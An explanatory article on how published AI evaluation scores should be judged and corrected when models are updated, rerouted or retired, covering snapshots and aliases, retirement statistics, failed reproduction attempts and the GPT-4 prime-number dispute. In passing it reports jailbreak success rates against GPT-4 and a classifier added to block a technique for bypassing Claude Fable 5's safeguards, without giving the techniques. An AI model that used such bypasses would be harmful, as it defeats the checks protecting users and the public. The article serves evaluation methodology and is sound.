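# Correcting published evaluation results for AI models that change or are withdrawn

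## What does a published evaluation result claim, and when is it wrong?

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives the model a set of tasks, marks its answers by some rule and publishes the resulting score or finding. The tasks may be mathematics problems, bugs in a computer program, questions from patients, or requests that the model should refuse. Developers publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Universities, public institutes and independent testers also publish results. Buyers use them to compare models, and developers use some of them to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

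Like all measurements, published evaluation results contain mistakes, such as a wrong entry in an answer key, an incorrect setting, or a script that averages the wrong column. In a laboratory science, the natural remedy is to repeat the measurement. This is often impossible for AI models, because the model tested is usually a commercial service that its owner may change from month to month and will eventually shut down. What should happen to the old figure then depends on exactly what its publisher claimed, which is usually much more than the headline number.

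### The parts of a result

Suppose an invented model, Heron 2, "scores 75%" on an invented test of 400 programming tasks. The full claim might be that on 10 March 2026, the 20 February snapshot of Heron 2 (a snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model) solved 300 of the 400 tasks, with one attempt at each. The model ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long it works before it answers. It worked through a harness, the software that presents the tasks, gives the model tools and manages how much of the earlier work it can still see. A program counted as a solution if it passed every hidden check, and the score is the unweighted share of tasks solved.

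That makes seven parts, and a change in any one of them gives a different claim.

| Part | As published (75%) | One change | New figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Version of 20 February | Version of 2 June, which solves 280 tasks | 70% |
| Settings | High effort | Medium effort, at which the model solves 264 | 66% |
| Harness | Keeps earlier reasoning in view | Discards it after each step; the model solves 240 | 60% |
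| Tasks | All 400 | 380, without 20 tasks that no correct program could pass | 78.9% |
| Scoring rule | Every check must pass exactly | Stray spaces no longer count as errors; 12 more programs pass | 78% |
| Statistical summary | Share of all tasks | Average of two rates, 85% on 300 easy tasks and 45% on 100 hard ones | 65% |
| Date | 10 March | 10 September, when a new filter blocks 16 tasks that the model used to solve | 71% |

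The figures for the June version, medium effort, the poorer harness and September can all be true alongside the 75%, because they describe other conditions. The repairs to the tasks and the scoring rule do affect the 75%. If 20 tasks were impossible, or if the checker rejected 12 good programs over stray spaces, some of the failures behind that figure were faults of the test. The 65% comes from the same 400 marks as the 75%, and neither average is an error unless the publisher describes one method and prints the result of another. If the 400 tasks are a random sample of tasks of that sort, the usual 95% margin is about four points either side of the 75%, so some of the differences in the table are hardly larger than sampling noise.

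Some publishers spell the parts out. The checklist in *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in deliberately odd languages, covers the sampling temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words), the limit on output length, the ban on tools and web access, the ten-second timeout, exact-match scoring and the statistical tests. But it lists model names, such as "GPT-5.4 xhigh" and "Gemini 3.1 Pro", without snapshot dates.

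The statistical summary is perhaps the part that publishers most often leave implicit. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt, and then audited its own ranking. Four further results depended on undocumented choices, including which measurement took precedence when a prompt had been measured in more than one campaign, and the timeout after which a slow model counted as unavailable. The paper remarks that readers of small evaluations remember the sorted list, which is the part that the sample size supports least. A ranking is thus a separate claim from the scores, and it can be wrong even if every score is correct.

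### Which model did the tester test?

Whether outsiders can get a copy of the model matters a great deal. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its output. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service. Some companies offer both kinds. *Models*, OpenAI's catalogue, lists the open-weight gpt-oss-120b alongside its closed models.

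A tester can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run the same version years later. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) caution that the developer may withdraw the download, and that hardware, software versions and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) can all affect behaviour. They advise researchers to record these details and, where they can, to store a copy.

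A tester identifies a closed model by its name. Some names refer to a specific snapshot, while others are aliases, which the provider can point at a different snapshot without changing the name. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company moved its alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An undated score for "chat-latest" could therefore belong to any of several models.

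The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that can move. As Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains, the company used to put a date in each snapshot's name, and "claude-sonnet-4-5" without a date was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 said that it typically moved such aliases within a week of a new release. From the 4.6 generation onwards it dropped the dates, and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) lists "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001", which is a dated snapshot, "claude-sonnet-4-6", which is also fixed though undated, and "gpt-4o", a name under which Michaelov and colleagues count three versions, with a default that may change at each release.

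A snapshot's name also doesn't fully identify the system that was tested. Anthropic states that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but that the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities can change. It calls the resulting differences in behaviour minor and occasional, but they have at times been large enough for users to complain. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025. The evaluation date is therefore part of the result, even when the snapshot is known.

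Michaelov and colleagues conclude that findings about a model apply reliably only to the specific runs of the specific instance tested. For findings to apply more broadly, they argue, a provider would have to let users name the exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give trustworthy assurances on both counts. They know of no provider that does so. Anthropic's fixed IDs partly meet the first condition, but each ID has a retirement date, and outsiders have only the company's word that the weights have not changed. The conclusion seems somewhat too strong for everyday purposes, since a documented promise of fixed weights is some evidence that next week's behaviour will resemble this week's. But it is a good rule for anyone who wants to call an old result mistaken.

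### How models change, and how they disappear

The most visible kind of change is a new snapshot, whether under a new name or behind an old alias. A silent update, which the provider makes without telling users, is harder to deal with. The bugs of 2025 were silent and unintended. Other silent changes are deliberate. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company retreated after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Testers could not have listed these limits among their test conditions, because the provider had hidden them.

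Providers also change default settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness around the company's models, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates when the tool's behaviour changed. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on 7 April it reversed this. A tester who left the setting alone would therefore have tested Opus 4.6 at high effort in February and at medium effort in mid-March, under the same model name. On 16 April the company added an instruction telling the models to keep their messages short. One evaluation showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. These changes did not affect people who called the models directly through the API, the interface for other software.

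Adding safeguards is another kind of change. It can alter which requests the model answers even if the weights stay the same, so it can affect both safety and capability results.

A model can also become unavailable, usually because its provider retires it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may be retired with two weeks' notice. The next section covers how often tested models have become unavailable. In a rollback, the provider withdraws a new version and restores the previous one, so tests of the withdrawn version can't be repeated. If a developer publishes test results and then cancels the release, outsiders never get access to the model.

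Suspension may be temporary. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) puts the gap at 19 days and notes that new safeguards accompanied the return. A tester who repeated a June evaluation in July would have tested a service with the same name but different safeguards.

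### False, superseded or uncheckable

People tend to call an old score "wrong" when it no longer fits, but the word covers three situations that call for different treatment.

A result was false when published if the full statement did not hold for that snapshot, under those conditions, on that date, whether or not the model later changed. The tester may have misconfigured the run, marked answers against a faulty key, miscalculated the average, or named one snapshot while an alias pointed to another. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its leading model, in September 2026. On 22 September it revised the system card's figures for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, "to correct for a misconfiguration in the previous evaluations" (OpenAI, 2026).

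A superseded result was right for the version tested but no longer describes the current model or test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' understanding of pictures. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised users who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Suppose a tester had tested GPT-6 Sol on a set of charts on 23 September and reported a poor score. That score would have been correct for the service as it ran that day, but out of date after the fix.

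If the bug lay outside the model, whether the poor chart score was true of GPT-6 Sol depends on what the tester claimed to have measured. Michaelov and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot separate a closed model's weights from the filters, hidden instructions and other software around them. If they are right, an outsider's result can only be about the service as a whole, and the chart score was true. A tester who wrote that the underlying network reads charts badly went beyond the evidence, as the bug shows.

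A result is uncheckable if nobody outside the provider can now confirm or refute it. OpenAI shut down the snapshot gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026. If a researcher published a score for it but did not keep the model's answers, a reader who suspects an error has nothing left to examine. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements, but testing either would produce a result for a different model. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, so access depends partly on money and standing.

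Whether a result can be checked has no bearing on whether it was true, so the loss of gpt-4-0314 is not evidence for or against its published score. Critics and publishers can both go wrong by confusing the two. A critic who runs an old test on today's model and gets a lower score may have shown only that the old result is superseded, not that it was false. A publisher who responds to a complaint about a faulty answer key by saying that the model has since changed has not addressed the complaint.

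### Re-marking, re-analysis and re-running

The options for dealing with a suspected error depend on what the tester kept. Re-marking means scoring stored answers again with a corrected answer key or scoring rule, and it requires the full answers and the tasks. In the invented case, someone who has Heron 2's 400 programs can relax the rule on stray spaces and find the 12 extra passes without running the model again.

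Re-analysis means recomputing a summary figure from stored scores with a corrected statistical method. It requires only the scores, but they must be listed task by task, because the rates for easy and hard tasks can't be recovered from the overall "75%". Re-running means giving the model the test again and collecting new answers. It requires the same model snapshot, settings and harness, and it is the only remedy when a faulty set-up produced the original answers. If the tester had run Heron 2 at medium effort by mistake, they could not work out from the stored programs how it performs at high effort.

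*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* comes with raw answers, derived scores and scoring scripts, so readers can re-mark and re-analyse the study even after its models are withdrawn. The main run left 4,310 rows, including 4 failed attempts and 16 duplicates of answers already obtained. The researchers kept the last successful answer in each case, which gave the planned 4,290. With the raw log, readers can revisit even small decisions like this one, for example by keeping the first answer instead.

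Scientific journals have long-standing forms and rules for telling readers about a fault that somebody has established or credibly alleged. A correction notice, or erratum, is a dated public statement of what was wrong in a published result and what replaces it. An expression of concern is a public warning that a result is in serious doubt while the facts remain unsettled. A retraction is a public statement that readers should no longer rely on a published finding, and it leaves the original on record.

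## How often has the tested model gone, and can it be tested again?

Providers usually retire a closed model within two years of releasing it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) draws on Siddiqui's list of 22 retirements at three companies. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, with a range of about 4 to 40 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. The sample is small, but Anthropic describes a similar practice. According to its help page *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release. A deprecated model still works but has a retirement date.

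Once a provider announces that date, anyone who wants to re-run a test has only the notice period to do it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy is to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. In an older copy of *Model Deprecations*, the promise was at least six months, with a footnote. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) notes that Google promises at least two weeks for preview models.

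Few people seem to use the notice period to compare the old model with the new one. Kim matched public code changes on GitHub with the official shutdown dates of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimates that 82% of the switches away from a retired model came after the shutdown. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test. Kim studied people who maintain applications, and researchers may be more careful. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only about one switch in seven came late. However, the API was an interface rather than a model, and leaving it took more planning.

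### Papers about models that have gone

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counts how often medical research depends on models that will soon be retired. The team searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for original research published between January 2022 and March 2026. They used GPT-4o to read 61,077 abstracts and pick out the existing models that researchers had applied to a biomedical task. Two people checked 50 of these extractions and found an average accuracy of 96.2%. The team looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 models that appeared most often.

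The researchers found 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. In 3,715 of these mentions (41.6%), the model had retired before the paper was published or was due to retire within 730 days of publication. This includes 256 mentions where the model had already retired by publication. The researchers treated open-weight models as never retiring. Among the 6,936 mentions of commercial models with known versions, the share retired or due to retire in that period was about 54%.

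A mention is one model named in one abstract, so a paper that compares three models counts three times. A mention does not show whether the authors kept the model's answers or whether anything in the paper is wrong. For the 256 mentions of retired models, the authors presumably collected the answers before the shutdown, and the provider retired the model while they were writing the paper or a journal was reviewing it.

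A mention of a model often doesn't identify the snapshot, and the study gives each model name a single retirement date. It lists GPT-4 under 23 October 2026, although OpenAI shut down the snapshot gpt-4-0314 in March. Some GPT-4 papers may therefore have lost their model months before the date the study uses. The researchers left out abstracts that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because nobody can match those names to one model. If the full papers are no more specific, readers can't tell which model was tested or whether it is still available.

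Most of the 41.6% was a forecast when the researchers compiled it. Only 898 of all the mentions concerned a model that its provider had already retired, so at least three-quarters of the 3,715 depended on announced dates. By the percentages in the study's table, nearly two-thirds depended on one date, 23 October 2026, which OpenAI had set for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1. Providers sometimes move such dates. Kim records that Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026. The 41.6% could also be too low, because GPT-4o had about 1,300 mentions and no retirement date, and the share will rise if OpenAI sets an early one.

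Publishing delays add to the problem. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that named it came out after its retirement. A reader who noticed a wrong setting in one of those papers could not re-run the test through Anthropic's ordinary service.

### Attempts to re-run published tests

A count of retired models can't show how often a missing model is the reason a study can't be re-run. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to re-run software engineering studies. They took 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 appeared to have complete code and data at first inspection, but the team managed to run only five. They repeated each of the five up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached $500, and treated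 an original figure as reproducible if it fell inside the range that covered 95% of the new results. Two of the five papers were only partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

Missing code and data were a more common obstacle than withdrawn models. Of the 85 papers, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to fix. Among the 18 more promising papers, six lacked files, six did not give enough detail about the versions of supporting software, five had faulty code, and five relied on a model that OpenAI had withdrawn. The team could run two of these last five, but the shutdown prevented it from reproducing part of each study. The other three never ran, though not solely because of the withdrawal, since each also had another fault, such as broken code or a discontinued outside service.

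Even where a re-run was possible, it often tested a different model. One of the five papers, by Pan and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other languages. In the re-run, Angermeir and colleagues got between about 46% and 55%. They used gpt-4-0613 because the original paper did not name a snapshot. The re-run can't show whether the original figure was wrong, the snapshots differed, or the rebuilt software behaved differently. Another paper specified the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the team ran a later one. Only 5 of that paper's 26 figures fell within the expected range.

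The team did not ask the original authors for help, so its count shows what an independent reader can do with the published materials. For the 13 unusable papers, the original authors might have supplied the missing files but could not have supplied the missing models. The reproduction study may also become impossible to repeat, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were on OpenAI's October 2026 shutdown list.

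Models can disappear much faster than this, even when their weights are open. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* tested eight open-weight variants through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The host withdrew four of them on 15 July, about a month later. By 17 August it had stopped serving 10 of the 15 models named in the paper. A reader who can still download the weights can run them elsewhere, but the author could not verify which weights the host had used, so a new copy may not match the original.

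The author had stored 293 raw outputs, which was enough to repeat most of the analyses without the host, but not to settle one suspected error. An earlier version of the study had called models from DeepSeek and Zhipu "structurally inaccessible". The author then noticed that the study's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged a slow answer as a connection failure. In trials on 11 models still in service, one needed nearly 78 seconds for a simplified version of the task, so the time limit could plausibly have caused the original failures. But the host had retired the models that failed, so the author could not establish the cause and withdrew the finding. Professional testers have the same problem. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, could not re-test all its earlier models when it changed its test.

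### The case against testing closed models, and the replies

Some researchers conclude that they should not base scientific claims on tests that outsiders can't repeat. Michaelov and colleagues argue this partly because of the two concerns described in the previous section, changing versions and the hidden software around a closed model. The hidden software also makes comparisons hard to interpret. If one of two services has a built-in calculator, it may score higher at arithmetic even though its underlying model is no better.

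Another objection is that closed services return mainly text, while many tests need the probabilities the model gives to particular words. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the physical situation, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is unusual but workable, and "water". Asking the model to choose between the two words is a different task, and it favours models with more training in answering questions. Some services report the probabilities of the words they produce, but the authors know of no current closed model that gives them for words the user chooses.

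How much this matters depends on the claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that some system can do a task, and to produce answers that can be checked independently, such as mathematical proofs. They also accept closed models in research on how people use AI and what harm it does, because those studies need the products people actually use. They consider closed models suitable for measuring or comparing performance only in principle, if providers first solve the problems of versions and hidden components. They rule out closed models for studying a model's internal workings.

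One option is to test a dated snapshot. This would improve on common practice, since 10 of the 18 promising packages that Angermeir and colleagues examined did not specify one. OpenAI has told users that it won't make changes that affect a pinned snapshot's outputs, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly shown how far this holds in practice. Citing a snapshot also doesn't keep it available for longer, so later readers may know which model they need but have no way to get it.

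Researchers can also run an open-weight model alongside the closed one. If the open model gives the same results on the same tasks five years later, the archived tasks, harness and scoring probably still work as they did. This narrows a dispute over the closed model's score but does not recover the closed model's answers. Michaelov and colleagues recommend using only open-weight models where possible. They suggest commercial hosts for researchers without powerful computers and say that such hosts solve the versioning problem. But the 2026 self-audit used open-weight models on a commercial host and still lost half of them. A stored copy of the weights is safer, provided that the researchers can run it.

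*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a collection of machine-written English and Czech texts, draws mostly on closed models, because an open model can be archived and used again later. The paper expresses regret at having missed the original GPT-3 and describes that model as "probably lost forever". Saving a closed model's answers first seems sensible for a tester with a limited budget, because they are the part of the experiment that nobody may be able to produce again.

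The case against using closed models in research is strongest when a researcher wants to explain why a model behaves as it does or predict how next year's version will behave. It is much weaker when the finding is that a service gave a user dangerous instructions on a particular date, because a complete record of the answer establishes that it happened, even if nobody can obtain it again. If researchers avoided closed models altogether, only the owners would test many of the most widely used systems.

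### Ways back to a withdrawn model

A recommended replacement can differ too much from the original model for its score to serve as a check on the old result. Siddiqui gave four open-weight models the same 50 cases, each requiring a decision to approve or decline. Ku later compared the answers of Llama 3.3 70B with those of GPT-OSS 120B, which Groq, the company hosting both, recommends as its replacement. The decisions differed in 19 of the 50 cases, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The models ran with different output limits and reasoning settings, so the gap does not come purely from the models.

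There are four possible ways of getting back to the original model, and in three of them the developer decides whether it happens.

| Route | Who controls it | What an outsider can verify | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps the weights | The developer | That the developer has made a public promise | Everything around the weights, if the developer later puts them back into service |
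| Access on request | The developer, which can refuse | The answers, but not which weights produced them | Serving software, safeguards and available settings |
| The developer runs a test for an outsider | The developer | The scoring, if the developer hands over the full answers | The harness, unless the outsider supplies it, and any undisclosed settings |
| A third party holds the model | The custodian, on terms agreed with the developer | That the stored file matches a fingerprint published earlier | Routers, filters and serving software, unless the developer deposits these too |

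Anthropic has made the most explicit promise to keep weights. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from that date, for at least as long as the company exists. A model that Anthropic tests and then cancels may fall outside this promise. Anthropic acknowledged that retiring models restricts research, and said that preserving the weights lets it make past models available again. It did not promise to make them available, and it named no outside body to check that the files exist.

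Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. This is a stronger argument against permanent public service than against occasional re-tests. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested that running an old model once a month would take negligible computing power, though reinstalling the software it depends on could cost more.

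Claude Opus 3 is the main example of renewed access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it in its chat application for paying users. Others can apply for API access, which the company said it intended to grant liberally. It made no such commitment for other models. Researchers investigating an error in an old Opus 3 result therefore have a reasonable chance of rerunning the test, while those with a Claude Sonnet 3.7 result would need Anthropic to make an exception.

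A tester who gets access still has to reconstruct the old conditions. The API is usually better for this than the chat application, where the provider's own instructions precede the user's question, but the API also changes. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings in the version dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes them now produces an error. Anyone repeating an old test at temperature zero would need an earlier version.

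Another company may keep offering a model after its developer withdraws it. Ku and Siddiqui note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 left Anthropic's services on 19 February 2026 but had later shutdown dates on Google Cloud. This can give a tester more time, but the host may use different serving software, so the tester should record the host along with the snapshot.

The return of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 shows how a restored service can give misleading results. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic added a classifier to block a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards, and warned that it might also block some legitimate coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Repeating a June coding test in July could therefore have produced a score that mixed answers from both models. Anthropic notified users when a request was rerouted,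 so a tester who logged the notices could separate the answers.

Developers give some outside testers better access than others. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's statement that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the earlier safeguards and the new ones. A developer can evidently let selected testers examine an old configuration alongside its successor, but academic researchers and journalists had no comparable offer.

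A developer that won't give an outsider access could still run the test itself and return the answers. Neither Anthropic's commitments nor its deprecation policy includes this. The outsider could mark the answers independently, but would have to trust the developer about which weights and settings it used. The outsider could partly check this against answers stored before the shutdown, because a new run of the same model should show a similar pattern.

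That comparison has to allow for ordinary variation. Siddiqui put each case to each model three times at temperature zero. The decision varied in only 2% of model-case pairs, but the exact wording of the reasons varied in 40% for the Llama models and 24% for the GPT-OSS models. Different wording is therefore poor evidence that the developer has used the wrong weights, but many different decisions would be a reason to ask questions.

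Another drawback of developer-run tests is that the outsider must hand over the tasks. The developer then sees any secret tasks, and later models may be trained on them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a research agenda, describes a possible technical solution. It combines secure hardware, which isolates data during processing, with a method of joint calculation in which neither party sees the other's inputs. An evaluator could then test a model without direct access to its unencrypted weights. The agenda leaves open whether such a system can be easy for providers to set up, leak nothing to either side and keep the model secure.

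The same technology could help a third party, such as a public archive or a testing institute, hold a retired model. If the developer published a digital fingerprint of the weights at release, anyone with access to the stored file could later confirm that it had not changed. Ku did this on a small scale by matching the fingerprint of the file listing the 22 retirements to the published one. A matching fingerprint for a model's weights would not prove that the public service had used those weights on the day of the original test. The developer would also have to deposit the filters and serving software, and the third party would have to protect a commercially valuable file from theft.

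Retesting a retired model through escrow, in which a neutral party holds the model, remains hypothetical. Ku and Siddiqui mention escrow only to say that retirement does not rule it out. According to Kim's summary of the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only Anthropic commits to preserving weights, and none commits to outside custody.

Ku and Siddiqui explain that Article 18 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep specified documents for ten years, and that Article 19 requires them to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Neither article requires a provider to keep the model itself in working order, so a regulator investigating an old test result could have the technical documentation and still be unable to re-run the test.

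## Did the model change, or was the test at fault?

A new score can fall short of an old one because the model got worse, because the test changed, or by chance, and often more than one of these is at work. Some notation helps to separate them. Let S(m,t) be the score of model m on test t, where "test" covers everything except the model: the tasks, settings, harness and scoring rule. The old score is S(m1,t1), the new one is S(m2,t2), and the gap between them has two parts:

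S(m2,t2) − S(m1,t1) = [S(m2,t1) − S(m1,t1)] + [S(m2,t2) − S(m2,t1)]

The first bracket compares the two models on the old test, so it gives the part of the score change due to the model. The second compares the two tests on the new model, so it gives the part due to the test.

Suppose the February snapshot of an invented model, Heron 2, scored 75% in March, and the provider then retired that snapshot. In the autumn, another tester tested the June snapshot with a newer harness and reported 62%.

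| | Old test (t1) | New test (t2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (m1) | 75%, on record from March | Nobody can run this now |
| New model (m2) | 70%, if the tester runs it now | 62%, as reported |

To split the 13-point fall, the tester runs the June snapshot on the old test. A score of 70% would mean that the model accounts for 5 points and the harness for 8. This works only if the old tasks, harness and scoring rule are still available. In some tests, a second AI model marks the answers or plays a customer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the choice of this model can affect the score considerably. If the provider has retired the second model too, nobody can measure S(m2,t1) or split the fall.

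The 8 points are the new harness's effect on the June snapshot, and its effect on the February snapshot might have been 3 points or 12. This matters when the new test is a repaired version of the old one, because correcting the March result then requires S(m1,t2), the February snapshot's score on the repaired test. Nobody can run that evaluation now, but if the repair affects only the marking, such as correcting a wrong answer key, re-marking the stored answers still gives the score.

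### Allowing for chance

The 5-point difference between the two snapshots could also be luck. Both attempted the same 400 tasks, so the tester can check this by comparing them task by task. Suppose both snapshots solved 260 tasks, only the February one solved another 40, only the June one solved another 20, and neither solved the remaining 80. Only the 60 tasks with different outcomes affect the difference. If the snapshots were equally good, those 60 would tend to split evenly, and chance would produce a split as lopsided as 40 to 20 only once or twice in a hundred comparisons. The 95% margin on the difference is just under 4 points, so the fall looks real. If each snapshot had instead attempted its own random sample of 400 tasks, the margin would be about 6 points, and a fall of 5 could easily be chance.

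The tester can do this only if the original tester published results for each task. Published margins of error may also be too narrow. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are roughly twice as wide as the published ones.

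### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute of this kind began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both snapshots of each model were still in service, so the researchers could give them the same test. In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already believed GPT-4 had got worse and took the result as confirmation.

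Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model with no skill would therefore score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "composite". So they also tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in its March version and "composite" in its June version, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

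More broadly, they argued that capability differs from behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, affects which of them it displays in response to a given prompt. In their view, the study showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Giving the same answer every time scores 50% on a balanced test, so GPT-4's June score fits the critics' account. The June snapshot called 98.7% of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but its two components add up to 98.7%.) GPT-4's March score is much better than guessing. If the March snapshot still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised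 about 70% of the composites, which is unexpected given the critics' results.

The two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About two-thirds of the random composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. GPT-4's score matches that figure, perhaps by coincidence, so the revised result doesn't establish that the March snapshot could test a number for primality. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that it listed the divisors to try and then gave an answer without doing any of the divisions. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its answers and thought the reasoning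 mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors.

The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. The March snapshot did so in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June snapshot's answers averaged 4 characters. The instruction added 24.4 points to accuracy in March and 0.1 in June. The model had clearly changed, and its score fell as a result, but the test could not support the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable at mathematics.

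The study's programming test shows how much the split can depend on which test one holds fixed. The researchers had GPT-4 answer 50 easy problems and submitted its answers to LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. In the revised study, they also removed any non-code text from the answers and resubmitted them, which gives all four scores.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Answers as given | Extra text removed |
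|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

The change due to the model is a fall of 42 points if its answers are run as given, but a gain of 18 if the extra text is removed first. The June snapshot had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which LeetCode could not run. Both figures are correct. A company that passed GPT-4's output straight to another program would have seen most of its answers fail, while a programmer who copied out the code would have noticed no decline. Anyone who reports the change due to the model should therefore state which test they held fixed. The fall of 42 points is far too large to be luck, but with only 50 problems, the gain of 18 is close to what chance could produce.

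A harness can also mask an improvement or create the appearance of one. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside LangChain, a software framework, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages. The score rose from 1.2% for the March snapshot to 37.8% for a later one. In one example, the March snapshot found the right answer but did not put it in the format LangChain required, which produced an error message. The 1.2% score was therefore due at least partly to a mismatch between model and harness.

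The safety results also changed. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards, the rate fell from 78% to 31%. The researchers labelled the answers to the sensitive questions by hand. A March finding that the jailbreak usually worked on GPT-4 was therefore correct at the time but out of date by June.

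### The BridgeBench dispute

In April 2026 a similar argument broke out over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark called BridgeBench, said on X that the model was "nerfed", meaning deliberately weakened. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports BridgeMind's claim that the model's accuracy on BridgeMind's hallucination test, which looks for invented information, had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. The model had fallen from second place to tenth.

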